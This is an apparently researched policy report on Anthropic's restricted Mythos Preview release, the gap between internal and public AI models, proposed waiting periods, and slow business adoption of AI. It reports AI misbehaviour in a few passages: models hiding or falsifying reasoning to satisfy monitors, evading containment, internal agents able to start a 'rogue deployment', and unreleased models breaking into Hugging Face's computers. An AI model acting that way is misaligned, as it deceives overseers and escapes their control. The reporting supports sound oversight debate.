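Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times to search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. The runs cost about $20,000 in computing, or about $20 each, and found several flaws, including one that people had missed for 27 years. Hiring a software engineer at $120 an hour for about four weeks would cost the same. At $20,000 per search, the $100 million in Glasswing credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches.

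Many companies could afford $20,000 to check software they depend on, so it is hard to argue that Mythos Preview was held back because it was too expensive for customers, at least for security work. The low cost also strengthens the safety explanation, because a criminal group could afford the same search.

Mythos Preview's price per token made it look more expensive than it was on some tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, it scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 at five times the price per token, so the total cost was about the same. Penn told Axios that Fable 5 could also have a lower cost per task than cheaper models. But results on one benchmark don't show how costs compare on long coding jobs.

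Even if each task is good value, Anthropic still needs enough capacity to meet demand. Mowshowitz thought that demand at $25 and $125 would have overwhelmed Anthropic's servers until its new computing deals took effect, but also that a wider release would have been unsafe and that Anthropic had done "the only responsible thing". In April, Mowshowitz saw a decent chance that the shortage would keep the model restricted well after the security threat had passed. The launch of Fable 5 two months later makes that look too pessimistic, although nobody could be sure in April how soon Anthropic would find more chips.

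### How much of the decision does each explanation account for?

Thompson gave more credit to Anthropic's caution after trying Fable 5. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June), Thompson accepts that the slow release was justified, but notes that Anthropic's safety policies often suit its business too. The block on distillation, for example, limits the spread of dangerous abilities but also protects Anthropic from competitors. Thompson thinks the company sincerely believes its safety arguments. If so, even honest statements from its staff can't show how much the commercial benefits mattered.

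Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to hold the model back. Every week without a public version meant lost sales, and the company launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for an IPO. The government's order three days after the launch showed that the safeguards were imperfect, and a company that cared only about safety might have waited longer.

Suppose Anthropic had excellent safeguards in April but no extra chips. It could still have sold Mythos Preview by the token, at a high price and with strict limits, much as OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers to its most expensive plan. More people would have used the model, though this would have left less computing capacity for Opus 4.6. Safety, rather than cost, therefore probably limited access for companies willing to pay the full price.

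If Anthropic had had plenty of chips but no new safeguards, it would probably still have kept the model from the public, as it has done with every Mythos version since, so more computing alone would not have helped those companies. People on a $20 subscription would have needed both better safeguards and more chips, because the model was too dangerous to offer them and Anthropic could not afford to include it in their plan. The hacking danger best explains why Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to almost nobody, while cost and capacity better explain why subscribers later had only rationed access to Fable 5.

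Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much computing Mythos Preview and Fable 5 need per token, how much serving capacity it had free in April, how much demand it expected, and how well its classifiers performed in each round of testing between April and June. The last month of the delay was due to capacity if the classifiers met Anthropic's standard in early May and the launch then waited for the chips from Colossus 1, and due to safety if the classifiers were still failing after those chips were running.

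## How far ahead are the models that companies keep to themselves?

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely from February 24, 2026. Ordinary customers could first buy a model of the same class, Fable 5, fifteen weeks later. Until then, Anthropic had a large internal-external gap, the difference between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one it sells. When this gap is large, release decisions may be keeping useful abilities from people who would pay for them. The gap also affects how fast AI improves, because developers use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

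### How to measure the gap

One measure of this lead is the time between a developer's first real use of a model and the day any customer can buy one as good. Another is the difference in ability between the best internal and best public models on a given date. The second is a better guide to what customers are missing, but outsiders can rarely measure it because they can't test the internal model.

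Time is easier to measure, though it is often unclear when to start counting. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes a February statement from OpenAI that its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to debug the training run and improve the training of later versions. Internal use therefore began before the model was finished. Counting from the end of training avoids this problem, but may include weeks of safety review when hardly anyone used the model.

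The same delay also puts a developer further ahead of its customers when models improve faster. Suppose a developer always starts selling a model 105 days after its staff begin to use it. METR estimates that the length of task a model can finish doubles about every 110 days. At that rate, the staff's model can handle tasks nearly twice as long as the customers' model can. If progress were twice as fast, it could handle tasks almost four times as long. The developer could then cut the delay to 70 days and still be further ahead of its customers than before.

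### What the known dates suggest

Only a few models have dates that outsiders can use.

| Model | Earliest known date | General availability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use from February 24, 2026 | June 9 (Fable 5, same class) | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training finished in July 2026 | None by November 5 | At least 3 months |
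| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Training finished in August or September | None by November 5 | At least 1 month |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Training finished in September or October | None by November 5 | Too recent to say |

METR reported the numbered models after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames and the months they finished training. Fable 5.2 went on sale four days after METR published its findings, so one of these models may have been released under that name. Others may never go on sale, and METR also found an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released.

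The best estimate for Anthropic in 2026 is a gap of three to four months between internal use and release. This rests mainly on Mythos Preview, the only recent model whose gap has both a start and an end date, and on Model 2, which had already gone unreleased for about as long. The gap could be a month for a minor update and six months or more for a model with unusually dangerous abilities. If METR's rate of progress applies, a gap of three to four months would mean Anthropic's staff can give their best model tasks about twice as long as customers can give theirs.

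Outsiders have less evidence about other developers. They don't know when OpenAI's staff began using GPT-6.2 Astra or when Google's began using Gemini 4 Argon.

The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models may now be growing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported, so most of its staff may have to wait for it too.

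The most striking evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other math problems. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography.

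These results don't show how many months ahead the unreleased models are. To measure the lead using the Riemann proof, one would have to have Fable 5.2 work on the same problem, with the same mathematician and the same amount of computing, and see how far it got. A developer can also use far more computing on a famous problem than a customer would pay for, so part of its advantage may come from inference rather than a better model.

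### What can anonymous employees tell us?

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Some models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers said that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

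Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the two companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company disputed that stronger models exist in the replies Mills quotes.

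Testimony like this is good evidence that the models exist and that staff are arguing about them. Other evidence supports both points, including the mathematical results, METR's list of models and Anthropic's announcement six days later that it had paused general releases. The testimony is much weaker evidence of how large the gap is, because "far more powerful" could describe a model three months ahead or a year ahead. Two dozen people also can't show what most employees think at companies that employ thousands, and the most worried employees have the most reason to call a reporter. Some of the two dozen may be repeating what the others told them.

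Both companies were still releasing strong models in November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so any decision to stop releasing frontier models altogether would be very recent. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's pause covers some newer models and lasts until the classifiers that block misuse improve. If so, inadequate safeguards are the main limit on deploying those models, as they probably were for Mythos Preview.

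### How much do the laboratories use their own models?

Anthropic's employees can use models that nobody else can buy, and they don't pay list prices, so the company is a partial test of what happens when release restrictions are eased and inference costs are lower. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

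Use is far lower almost everywhere else. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, fewer than half of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at all. But Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled with Claude, and many of them helped to build it. Much of their work is programming, where tests catch many mistakes within minutes. They also don't need to persuade a sceptical IT department to give Claude access to files. A hospital given the same models for free would not soon have Claude doing 90% of any kind of work.

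The increase between February and August is more informative because it happened within one company. Anthropic's staff already had privileged access in February, yet Claude led less than 1% of the research. Better models, starting with Mythos Preview at the end of February, probably explain much of the rise, along with better tools and more practice. Extra chips may also have helped, since Anthropic's supply grew from May and research competes with customers for the same computing. Still, the figures suggest that privileged access was not enough for Claude to lead research until it became capable enough.

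Anthropic's researchers told METR that most progress comes from people working with AI's help and little from AI working on its own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is compatible with Claude writing nearly all the code, because somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

In February, OpenAI's staff described similar uses of GPT-5.3-Codex, which tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes, and built applications that showed researchers how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of having an AI researcher by March 2028.

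### How much faster does this make research?

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

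Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to assess risk, for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's 2025 trial is another reason for caution, because programmers expected AI to speed them up but it slowed them down.

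A twelvefold gain for individuals could still produce only a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half the project goes 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast. The other half might be spent waiting for experiments to finish, and a faster programmer can't shorten that wait without more chips. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the real fractions.

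METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's technical report on its small Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is visible only if one counts internal models. If Wildeford is right, people who judge AI progress by the products they can buy will notice the change months late. But METR got only 1.4 times when it included all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing Anthropic's models gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

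Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

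Company statements can also be less informative than the private documents behind them. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

### Why internal use has its own risks

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, described two dangers of internal deployment. A company might use a misaligned model to develop its successors, and people could then lose control of AI without anyone outside the company noticing. A company with much better AI than everyone else might also gain a great deal of power before governments or the public understood what it had. At the time, these were mostly scenarios about future systems.

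By the spring of 2026, METR had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

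In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Why the gap may widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects leading companies to stop selling anything close to their best models. This is partly because faster progress turns the same release delay into a larger difference in ability, but he thinks the delay will also grow.

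Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research. A company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want, such as designing slides, which its own researchers may not need. If a few weeks' lead in research could be worth more than any product, the company may decide to put its engineers on research instead.

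Public reaction could give companies another reason to keep their best models to themselves. If each release threatens another group of jobs, companies may expect governments to respond, which they could avoid by using the models quietly. Sales would then matter less to them than reaching superintelligence first. This argument is weaker for a company that needs revenue to pay for its chips. Anthropic has about $895 billion of spending commitments, and its customers won't keep paying for old models if a competitor sells better ones. A company could stop selling its best models more easily if its rivals did the same.

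### Two proposals for a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, which exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

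Patel would also require the model to be on public sale while the developer waits. No developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public.

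The rules would have had very different effects on Mythos Preview. The dates below assume that its training finished on February 24 and that the launch of Fable 5 counts as its public release.

| Rule | Waiting period | First use for building better models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | 14 days after training | March 10 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days after training | April 25 to May 25 |
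| Patel's proposal | 90 days after public release | September 7 |

Patel's rule would have delayed that use by more than six months, mostly because the safeguards for a public release took so long. The rule would also give developers a strong reason to finish the safeguards, since they couldn't use the model to speed up their research while they were still working on a classifier, for example. Patel expects the public to find faults that staff had missed, and governments to see how capable AI has become before the next model exists.

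The central dispute is whether a model that is too dangerous to release to the public must also be too dangerous to use for research. Patel argues that if monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor. This argument is persuasive for models that deceive their developers, but less so for an obedient model whose safeguards a determined customer can get around, because a screened employee isn't trying to make a weapon. Selling that model to everyone might be more dangerous than using it carefully inside the company.

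A company could also meet Patel's rule while giving the public little access. It might charge a very high price for the model, limit each customer to a few questions a day or block whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5. A workable law would have to define how much access counts as public, and regulators would have to decide whether using a model to clean data or debug a training run counts as building its successor.

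Amodei's proposal is easier to follow but may achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. In the first essay, Amodei hoped that pacing could add a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The exact delays depend on one speculative simulation, but the same reasoning should apply more widely, and it suggests that Patel's longer wait would slow progress more.

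Enforcement is another difficulty. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work during its 14 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, but outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company to check such claims. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but doubts that evaluators will get the access they need, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

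According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waits 90 days while the others continue could lose most of its lead. OpenAI has called for common standards for the same reason, and wants safeguards in place before AI crosses each in a series of capability thresholds.

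Others object to the goal of slowing AI down. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warned in August that slower progress could delay new cures and other large benefits, although they support preparing for a slowdown in case one is needed. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and Casar argues that slowing it down isn't enough.

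Amodei's waiting period would not narrow the internal-external gap by itself, because it does not require developers to sell their models. Under its current rule, Anthropic can start using a new model to build the next one after two weeks, and can keep the new model from customers for as long as it likes.

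## Why do organisations leave available models unused?

Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), although anyone can subscribe to a capable model for $20 a month. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to the same survey from last winter. Only about 10% of the businesses asked had replied, but the survey covers business conditions in general, so interest in AI probably had little effect on who answered.

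The headline figure weights all businesses equally, so a plumber with two employees counts as much as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the businesses that use AI employ 32% of workers, and that 57% of these businesses use it in three or fewer business functions.

Surveys of managers suggest much wider use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. A large company counts under this measure even if only one department uses AI. The Bank of Canada (2026) asked 314 firms about their leaders and their operations. In a typical week, 70% of the leaders used AI, yet more than half of the firms either used it rarely or did not use it and had no plans to start. Leaders' unfamiliarity with AI therefore can't fully explain why firms use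 it so little.

### What reasons do firms give?

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* presents Census Bureau data for the state, which closely track the national figures. About 56% of businesses, both in North Carolina and nationally, did not plan to use AI in the next six months. The report also lists their reasons, and a business could give more than one. The last column converts the figures into shares of all businesses in the state.

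| Reason for not planning to use AI | Businesses with no plans | All businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Cost | 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% | 3% |

Few firms name cost, which fits the evidence that token prices seldom rule out using AI for skilled work. The department doesn't single out poor quality or legal rules, so it is unclear how many firms name those. The first row may also include some complaints about quality, because a firm that tried a chatbot and got useless answers could reasonably call AI "not applicable".

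Other firms may be wrong to think they have no use for AI. A language model can't lay tiles, for example, but it could help a roofer write quotes and chase unpaid bills. Writing is the most common use of generative AI in the Census data.

In the EU, about 70% of the firms that considered AI but don't use it name a lack of expertise. These firms are only 11.1% of all EU firms, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI). Firms that name a lack of expertise make up 7.76% of all EU firms, close to the 6% in North Carolina. Many of the rest never considered using AI, and a cheaper or stronger model won't help them if they never consider one.

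### OpenAI's capability overhang

People who already pay for AI may still use little of what it can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) measures this gap among ChatGPT Plus subscribers by counting the reasoning tokens they use. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that they also sent about two and a half times as many messages.

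These subscribers all pay $20 for the same models, and harder questions cost them nothing extra until they reach a usage limit. Price and restricted release therefore can't explain much of the difference.

But the difference doesn't show that the median subscriber is missing out. An accountant uses spreadsheets far more than a shop manager does, but the manager may be using them as much as the job requires. Reasoning tokens measure how much computation the model does, not the value of its answer. OpenAI also reports that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. Some of those users may have no data to analyse, according to heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*.

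OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim. Its report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that sells governments help with adopting AI. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing, which the company sells. Heavier use of a flat-rate plan brings in no extra money, so OpenAI would gain mainly from upgrades and from contracts with businesses and governments.

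The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suggests that if people open ChatGPT only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it may not be very useful to them. He suspects that OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it has not found a product most people need.

Before GPT-5 launched in August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after those models were released. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. People's needs had not changed overnight, so many had probably never picked the right model from the menu. Some of the increase may instead reflect wider access, since most ChatGPT users don't pay. GPT-5 may also have used reasoning on questions that didn't need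 it.

In *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI has since reported a widening gap between the top 10% of its business customers and typical ones. In June the top firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Much of the gap probably comes from agents, which use far more tokens than chats, so the difference in useful work may be much smaller.

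### From buying a model to using it

A generally available model has no information about a particular company's customers or contracts. To answer a sales enquiry well, it may need access to the customer database and past proposals. OpenAI offers plugins that connect its agents to such systems. In a given week, 21% of active users at its top firms use them, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI itself. Some customers need more help. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to build a tool that gives personalised advice on applying pesticides.

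Each connection can expose confidential records, so someone has to check its **security**. OpenAI planned to offer its tools to German government agencies through the software company SAP and its subsidiary Delos, on cloud infrastructure that meets Germany's privacy and security standards. Firms that have already done security work seem to adopt AI sooner. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a study of French firms in which having data-security systems and computer training in 2018 predicted first-time use of AI in 2020. Well-run firms may do all of these things earlier, so the security systems may not be the cause.

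Firms may also have to **redesign the work**. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients, built custom versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. Franke reviews and personalises each reply. OpenAI, which chose this example to promote its product, reports that this saves an estimated third of the doctor's time. Most businesses that use AI have not reorganised anything for it, according to the Census data.

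People remain **legally responsible** for work that a model drafts. The blog post *O-Ring Automation* describes a lead-poisoning case involving the Chicago Housing Authority in which a lawyer filed briefs with invented citations. The lawyer and the senior partner who had signed off on the work both received sanctions. A partner who has read about that case may well forbid AI drafting or insist that someone look up every citation.

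Doctors face malpractice claims, and professional codes and medical device regulation also limit how far they can rely on a model, even one that often gives the right diagnosis. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A majority used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes.

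### Does adoption move at the speed of organisations?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that obstacles like these will make AI take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little for the last. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the people involved know how much the delay costs.

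They also warn that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means making a capability available rather than putting it to real use. Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI while it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Businesses used to overestimate how fast they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. By late 2025 their forecasts had become accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were.

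Coding agents are a hard test for this theory because they spread so fast. By early 2026, 92% of developers used AI coding tools every month, according to figures in The Pragmatic Engineer. Software has few regulators, and a programmer can install an agent in minutes. Agents are now spreading to other professions. Among OpenAI's business customers, 108 times as many people in legal work used Codex each week in the summer as in February, though the February number was probably very small.

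Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, accept that adoption has been "exceptionally rapid" but argue that agents speed up only the middle of the job. People still have to decide what to build, then check the result and answer for it. The payments company Block, for example, announced 4,000 layoffs in February and attributed them to AI, but a data scientist who worked there reported "very limited gains in productivity".

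*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the programmer increased lines of code written by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes ready for review) by 65%, and finished releases by only 20%. When developers also used autocomplete and agents that work alone, releases rose by 30% in total.

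Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage where both matter equally, a simplified version of their model is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Eight times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would do no better than that. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

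The number of releases may understate the gain, because each release may now contain more and the study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. But although more new apps appeared in the main app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

The adoption of coding agents shows that people can change how they work within months when they don't need permission, so "decades" seems too long for that stage. The small rise in releases supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the rest of an organisation moves more slowly, but it doesn't show that better models can't help. Demirer and colleagues expect that the bottleneck could ease if models write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages.

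### Why automating one step may not pay

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains why a firm might rationally leave a good model unused. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, one bad step can ruin the result even if every other step is done well.

Suppose a job has five steps and is worth $100 if every step goes right and nothing otherwise. A person gets each step right 80% of the time, and AI would do so 99% of the time. Automating a step costs $12 per job, including software, integration and supervision.

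| Steps automated (invented) | Chance that all five go right | Expected value | Cost of automation | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | $33 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 41% | $41 | $12 | −$4 |
| 2 | 50% | $50 | $24 | −$7 |
| 3 | 62% | $62 | $36 | −$7 |
| 4 | 77% | $77 | $48 | −$4 |
| 5 | 95% | $95 | $60 | +$2 |

A firm that tries automating one step at a time loses money and will probably stop, even though automating the whole job would be profitable. Each automated step is worth more when the others are reliable, so the first adds about $8 and the fifth about $18. Adoption can therefore come all at once after a long period of little apparent change.

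Partial automation can still be profitable if it gives people more time for the remaining steps. In Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can take more care over strategy. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In the five-step example, if automating one step let the worker get each of the other four right 85% of the time instead of 80%, the job would be worth about $52, and the firm would gain $7 after costs. The O-ring argument is therefore a reason to expect uneven adoption, but it doesn't mean automating part of a job is always pointless.

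The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that firms gain most when AI can do several consecutive steps. If a model can do only the second and fourth of five steps, people have to hand work to it twice and take it back twice. If a somewhat better model can also do the third, they do each only once. Measures like observed exposure don't account for this because they add up tasks separately.

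Many jobs are not like this, though. One poor reply to a customer doesn't ruin the next, and a firm can automate the easy replies and leave the rest to staff. The theory fits a legal filing or a software release much better than a receptionist's work, so it probably isn't the main reason so few receptionists use AI.

### Do people get better at using AI?

People who have used Claude for longer get better results from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports on one million conversations and API requests from February 2026. Experienced users succeeded about four percentage points more often than newcomers, after Anthropic adjusted for task type, model, purpose and country. They were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the task alone. They went back and forth with it more and gave it harder tasks.

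Some of this difference may reflect who keeps using Claude. People who get poor results are more likely to give up, and early adopters were probably more comfortable with technology from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. To see the effect of people giving up, suppose half of all newcomers succeed 75% of the time and half 55%, for an average of 65%. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are still using Claude a year later, the average among those who remain is 69%, four points higher even if nobody has learned anything. Another limitation is that Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

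Anthropic could separate the two explanations by following the same people from their first week, including those who later quit, and comparing each person's later results with their earlier ones. It would still have to account for models improving in the meantime. A company could run a cleaner test by training a random half of its staff to use AI and comparing them with the rest.

In Anthropic's 2026 user survey, people with at least 15 years of work experience gave estimates of the share of their work AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that it lacks the judgement and awareness of context their work requires. The more experienced workers may know things about their jobs that newer colleagues have yet to learn, and they may also have tried AI less. People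 who more often handed whole tasks to Claude thought it could do more of their work, but they may have seen it succeed or may have trusted it from the start. About 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, and the survey covers only people who already use Claude fairly often, so it can't explain why other people never start.

Companies are also learning how to use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to workers' roles and company finances. It found that existing customers used ChatGPT more intensively over time, and concluded that firms are still working out how to fit AI into their work. Better models could also explain part of the growth, and some of the researchers work for OpenAI. Six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, its early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than its executives. The people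 with the power to reorganise the work may therefore have less practice with the tool than early-career staff.
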